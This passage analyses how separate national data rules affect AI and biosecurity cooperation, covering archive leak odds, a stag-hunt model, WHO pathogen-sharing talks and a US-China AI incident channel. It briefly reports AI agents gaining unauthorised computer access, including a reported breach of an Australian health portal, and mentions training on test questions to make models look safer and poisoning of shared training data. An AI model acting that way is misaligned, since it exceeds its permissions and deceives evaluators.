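Companies resist audits mainly because they want to protect trade secrets and private information. A rival who saw the full corpus would learn which sources the developer considers valuable and how it mixes them, and every copy an auditor holds is another that could be stolen. Auditors can reduce this risk by working at the developer's offices and taking nothing away, but the developer then has more control over what they see.

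## What separate data rules do to international cooperation

A country that caught every breach at home would still depend on the other countries that hold the same data to protect it. A copied file is as good as the original, so someone who wants a dangerous dataset needs only one careless holder, however well the others guard their copies.

Suppose 20 archives around the world hold the same dataset, and each has a 95% chance of keeping it secure for the next ten years. If their failures are independent, the chance that none of them leaks it is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so a leak is more likely than not.

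Perfect security at one of the 20 archives would raise the chance of no leak at any of them only to 38%. If every archive had a 99% chance of avoiding a leak, the overall chance would rise to 82%. Cutting the number of archives to five, without improving security at any of them, would raise it to 77%. Keeping fewer copies is probably cheaper, but 15 holders would have to delete their data and rely on the other five for access, which is a lot to ask when the holders are in different countries.

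### When two states will both restrict

Suppose two states each hold a dataset that could help an AI model design a more dangerous virus. A state that restricts its dataset loses 3 units because its research slows and it has to maintain secure facilities. If both states restrict their data, each gains 10 units from being safer. If only one does, anyone can still get the data from the other, so neither gains any safety. The numbers are invented to show how the choice works.

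| | State B restricts | State B leaves its data open |
|---|---|---|
| State A restricts | A gets 7, B gets 7 | A gets −3, B gets 0 |
| State A leaves its data open | A gets 0, B gets −3 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If each state expects the other to restrict, both will, because backing out would mean giving up 7. If each expects the other to leave its data open, neither will restrict, because doing so would lose it 3 and bring no benefit. Both outcomes are stable, so the states could get stuck in the worse one even though they want the same thing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. If a state lost more than 10 by restricting, neither would do it, whatever it expected of the other.

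Distrust matters more when restriction has a higher cost. At a cost of 3, a state should restrict if it thinks the other state has more than a 30% chance of keeping the data secure, but at a cost of 8 that chance must be more than 80%. Even a completely sincere partner would succeed only 36% of the time if it kept its data in 20 archives like those above. Both points favour narrow restrictions, which have a low cost and involve few copies.

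A race between the states makes agreement harder. Suppose that when only one state restricts its data, the other gains 2 from faster progress and the restricting state loses another 5 by falling behind. At the original cost of 3, each state would need to be about 62% sure that the other will restrict before doing so itself. If the gain from cheating were 9 instead of 2, each state would do better by cheating whatever the other did, and mutual restriction would no longer be stable without inspections and penalties. With a one in ten chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed 20, twice the benefit of the agreement, to deter cheating. A low chance of detection is realistic because tests for forbidden training data miss so much.

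A state that is behind in AI has reason to be suspicious when its rival proposes a limit, because a limit that applies equally to both sides may preserve the rival's lead. The history of talks between the United States and China fits this pattern fairly well. At a 2024 meeting in Switzerland on the dangers of AI, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see "a trap" in any American proposal to limit a capability.

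The same article attributes the revival of talks in 2026 to alarm in both capitals over Mythos, an Anthropic AI system that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. In the model's terms, the two governments only had to think that the benefit of acting together had grown, even if they trusted each other no more than before.

The two-state model is too pessimistic in one respect, because a country that produces most of the data can achieve something by restricting it alone. This is roughly the American position on the most dangerous pathogen data. But Bloomfield and colleagues think their Biosecurity Data Levels can work in the long run only if every country with significant biology laboratories adopts similar rules. Otherwise researchers could do the same work wherever the rules are weakest and publish the results online.

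Proponents expect countries to agree to restrict training data, since no country gains from the spread of dangerous AI capabilities, and they cite the Human Genome Project as a precedent. The project is encouraging evidence that countries can agree on common technical standards, but much weaker evidence that they will agree to restraint, because its members agreed to publish data. If one member had held back its share, the others would still have had the rest of the genome, whereas one member of an agreement to withhold data could defeat it by releasing the data.

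### Pathogen data in exchange for vaccines

Countries share pathogen data because a new disease rarely stays where it started. A pathogen genome from the first patients lets laboratories elsewhere develop tests, look for cases and begin designing a vaccine. The country that sends the genome often has no vaccine factories, so it wants some assurance that it will receive the resulting tests and vaccines.

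Without that assurance, a country may stop sharing. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the WHO's laboratories, complaining that foreign companies could use them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. WHO members adopted a separate sharing agreement for pandemic influenza in 2011, but it does not cover other diseases.

The Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025 and the WHO describes as legally binding, is supposed to fill that gap. But governments postponed the hardest part, an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS), and countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished. According to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026), the PABS system is meant to put rapid sharing of pathogens "on equal footing" with fair sharing of the resulting vaccines,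 tests and treatments.

Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of their production of the relevant products in a pandemic emergency as they made them, at least 10% as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, points out that the annex still has to define who counts as a participating manufacturer. Until it does, the number of doses that 20% represents is unknown.

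Negotiators disagree about whether people who download genetic sequences should have to identify themselves. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported after the July 2026 round that developed countries wanted anonymous access. Developing countries object that they could not enforce a company's obligations under such a system, because nobody could show that the company had used their data. Anonymous access is faster, however, since scientists can start work without waiting for a lawyer to approve a contract.

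The September round dealt with more basic matters, such as which laboratories and sequence databases should take part, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports developing countries. The draft defined a pathogen with pandemic potential as one that could spread continuously among people and cause a pandemic emergency, but left open whether to list particular pathogens or exclude influenza.

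Another two weeks of talks ended on 13 November without an agreed text. Negotiators made progress on both access and benefits and scheduled further rounds for January, February and March, according to *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), an AFP report on Boursorama. In WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), governments repeated their aim of finishing in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, a year later than first planned.

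### How AI limits could upset the bargain

The biosecurity proposals would end anonymous access to nearly all new genomes of viruses that infect people, because even the lowest restricted level requires managed access and activity logs. This could help the developing countries' case, because the same registration system could be used to enforce a contract on vaccines and to watch for suspicious downloads.

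The higher levels are more likely to harm cooperation. Suppose a laboratory in Central Africa sequences a new virus and sends the genome to an international database. An American laboratory then measures which mutations help the virus resist vaccines, and the results go into a secure American facility. The African scientists who found the virus must then ask an American agency for permission to study the results. If the agency refuses, or takes six months to reply, their government has a good reason to withhold the next genome.

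The annex could prevent this by counting access to such results as one of the benefits and guaranteeing approval for qualified scientists from the country that supplied the sample. They would work inside the secure facility, so no more copies would be made. This would be harder to arrange with the United States, which produces most of the sensitive data. It says its withdrawal from the WHO, the organisation negotiating the exchange, took effect on 22 January 2026.

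Separate national rules would also complicate the exemption for outbreaks. A vaccine team may need measurements from laboratories in five countries, each with its own panel to decide when an outbreak is serious enough to lift the restrictions. The team would then have to wait for the slowest panel. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* argues that open data is most valuable just when the biosecurity case for restricting it is strongest. The panels could therefore easily disagree. One trigger for all countries, such as a WHO declaration, would at least let them lift the restrictions together.

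These effects are predictions. The dispute that has held up the annex is about medicines and contracts, and no country seems to have refused to share a genome because of an AI-related limit. But Indonesia's decision shows that governments will withhold data when they think the exchange is unfair, even at some risk to everyone's health.

### Joint tests and incident reports

AI safety work also needs some data to cross borders, though usually much less than training does. Nine countries and the European Union, but not China, launched a network of national AI institutes in November 2024. The network has run joint tests of models in several languages. To compare results, the institutes need the same questions, reliable translations and an agreed way of scoring the answers. With an open-weight model, each institute can run its own copy, so only the questions, answers and scores have to travel.

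Sharing test questions with a rival is riskier. The rival's developers could train on them and make a model look safer than it is, and questions about weapons might reveal what a government knows. An institute can avoid this by running its private questions on the other country's model and sending back only the scores, but the other country then has to trust the scores.

A ban on training data could accidentally interfere with safety tests, because the same set of automatically graded tasks can serve as a training environment or a safety test. Dagher's proposed ban on sales to Chinese developers would exempt open-source environments, so sharing a public test would be legal, but a company that shared a private one with a Chinese laboratory might be breaking the law. An explicit exemption for safety testing would solve most of this problem, though officials would still have to stop vendors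 from relabelling training material as tests.

The United States and China took a first step towards exchanging such information in September 2026, when they announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for telling each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and Beijing uses "AI". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the two governments had not settled which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share.

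Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

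Data rules threaten joint investigations more than emergency alerts. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American hospital's computers. A first warning would need very little data, perhaps the time of the attack and the internet addresses involved. Finding out why the attack happened would take much more, including the agent's instructions and a log of its actions, which might contain patients' records, trade secrets or material that Chinese law treats as "important data". If officials had to approve each export, the investigation could stall for months. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect the sensitive information they exchange.

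Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the talks to include sharing good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi had called for more coordination against AI safety risks. Bessent also announced an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, but none of the written statements from the meeting included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

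Neither that understanding nor the two countries' 2024 agreement to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons requires anyone to send data abroad. A working incident channel would be a harder test of cooperation under separate data rules, and there is no public record of either government using it.

### The case for separate systems

Separating training data helps protect against shared mistakes. If every developer trains on one archive and somebody poisons it, every model may have the same hidden flaw. With 20 separate archives, each with an independent 5% chance of serious corruption, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be corrupted, but it is almost impossible that all of them will be. This trade-off is worthwhile for a system that answers medical questions, because doctors in other countries would still have sound models and might notice the error.

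A secret held in several archives gets out if any one of them leaks. If 20 archives each have a 5% chance of leaking and fail independently, the chance that none leaks is 36%. If they had identical weaknesses and could fail only together, it would be 95%. Separate systems can therefore make AI services more resilient, but they make it harder to keep dangerous data out of circulation.

Separate training data also does not keep a malfunctioning model inside its own country. VOA reports that Australia found an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The agent reached Australia over the internet, regardless of where its training data came from. Nobody seems to have measured whether models trained on separate national corpora make fewer of the same mistakes, so the case for separation rests mostly on reasoning rather than measurement.

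There is better evidence that governments can use restrictions as bargaining tools, though most of it concerns physical goods. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. China threatened countermeasures, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire. An economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* thought the new limits gave Beijing a strong reason to keep negotiating and hold off on restricting rare earths again. The two governments also kept talking about AI despite the pressure over chips.

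Competition between the United States and China may have limited their cooperation. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

Data gives a government less bargaining power than minerals do. A government can resume a ban on gallium exports if talks fail, but it cannot take back a dataset, so it can trade each one only once. It has more leverage with data it will keep producing, such as genomes from future outbreaks. Developing countries are using this leverage in the WHO talks, which has kept vaccines on the agenda but has also helped delay the agreement by a year. During that year, countries have had to rely on voluntary sharing for most new diseases.
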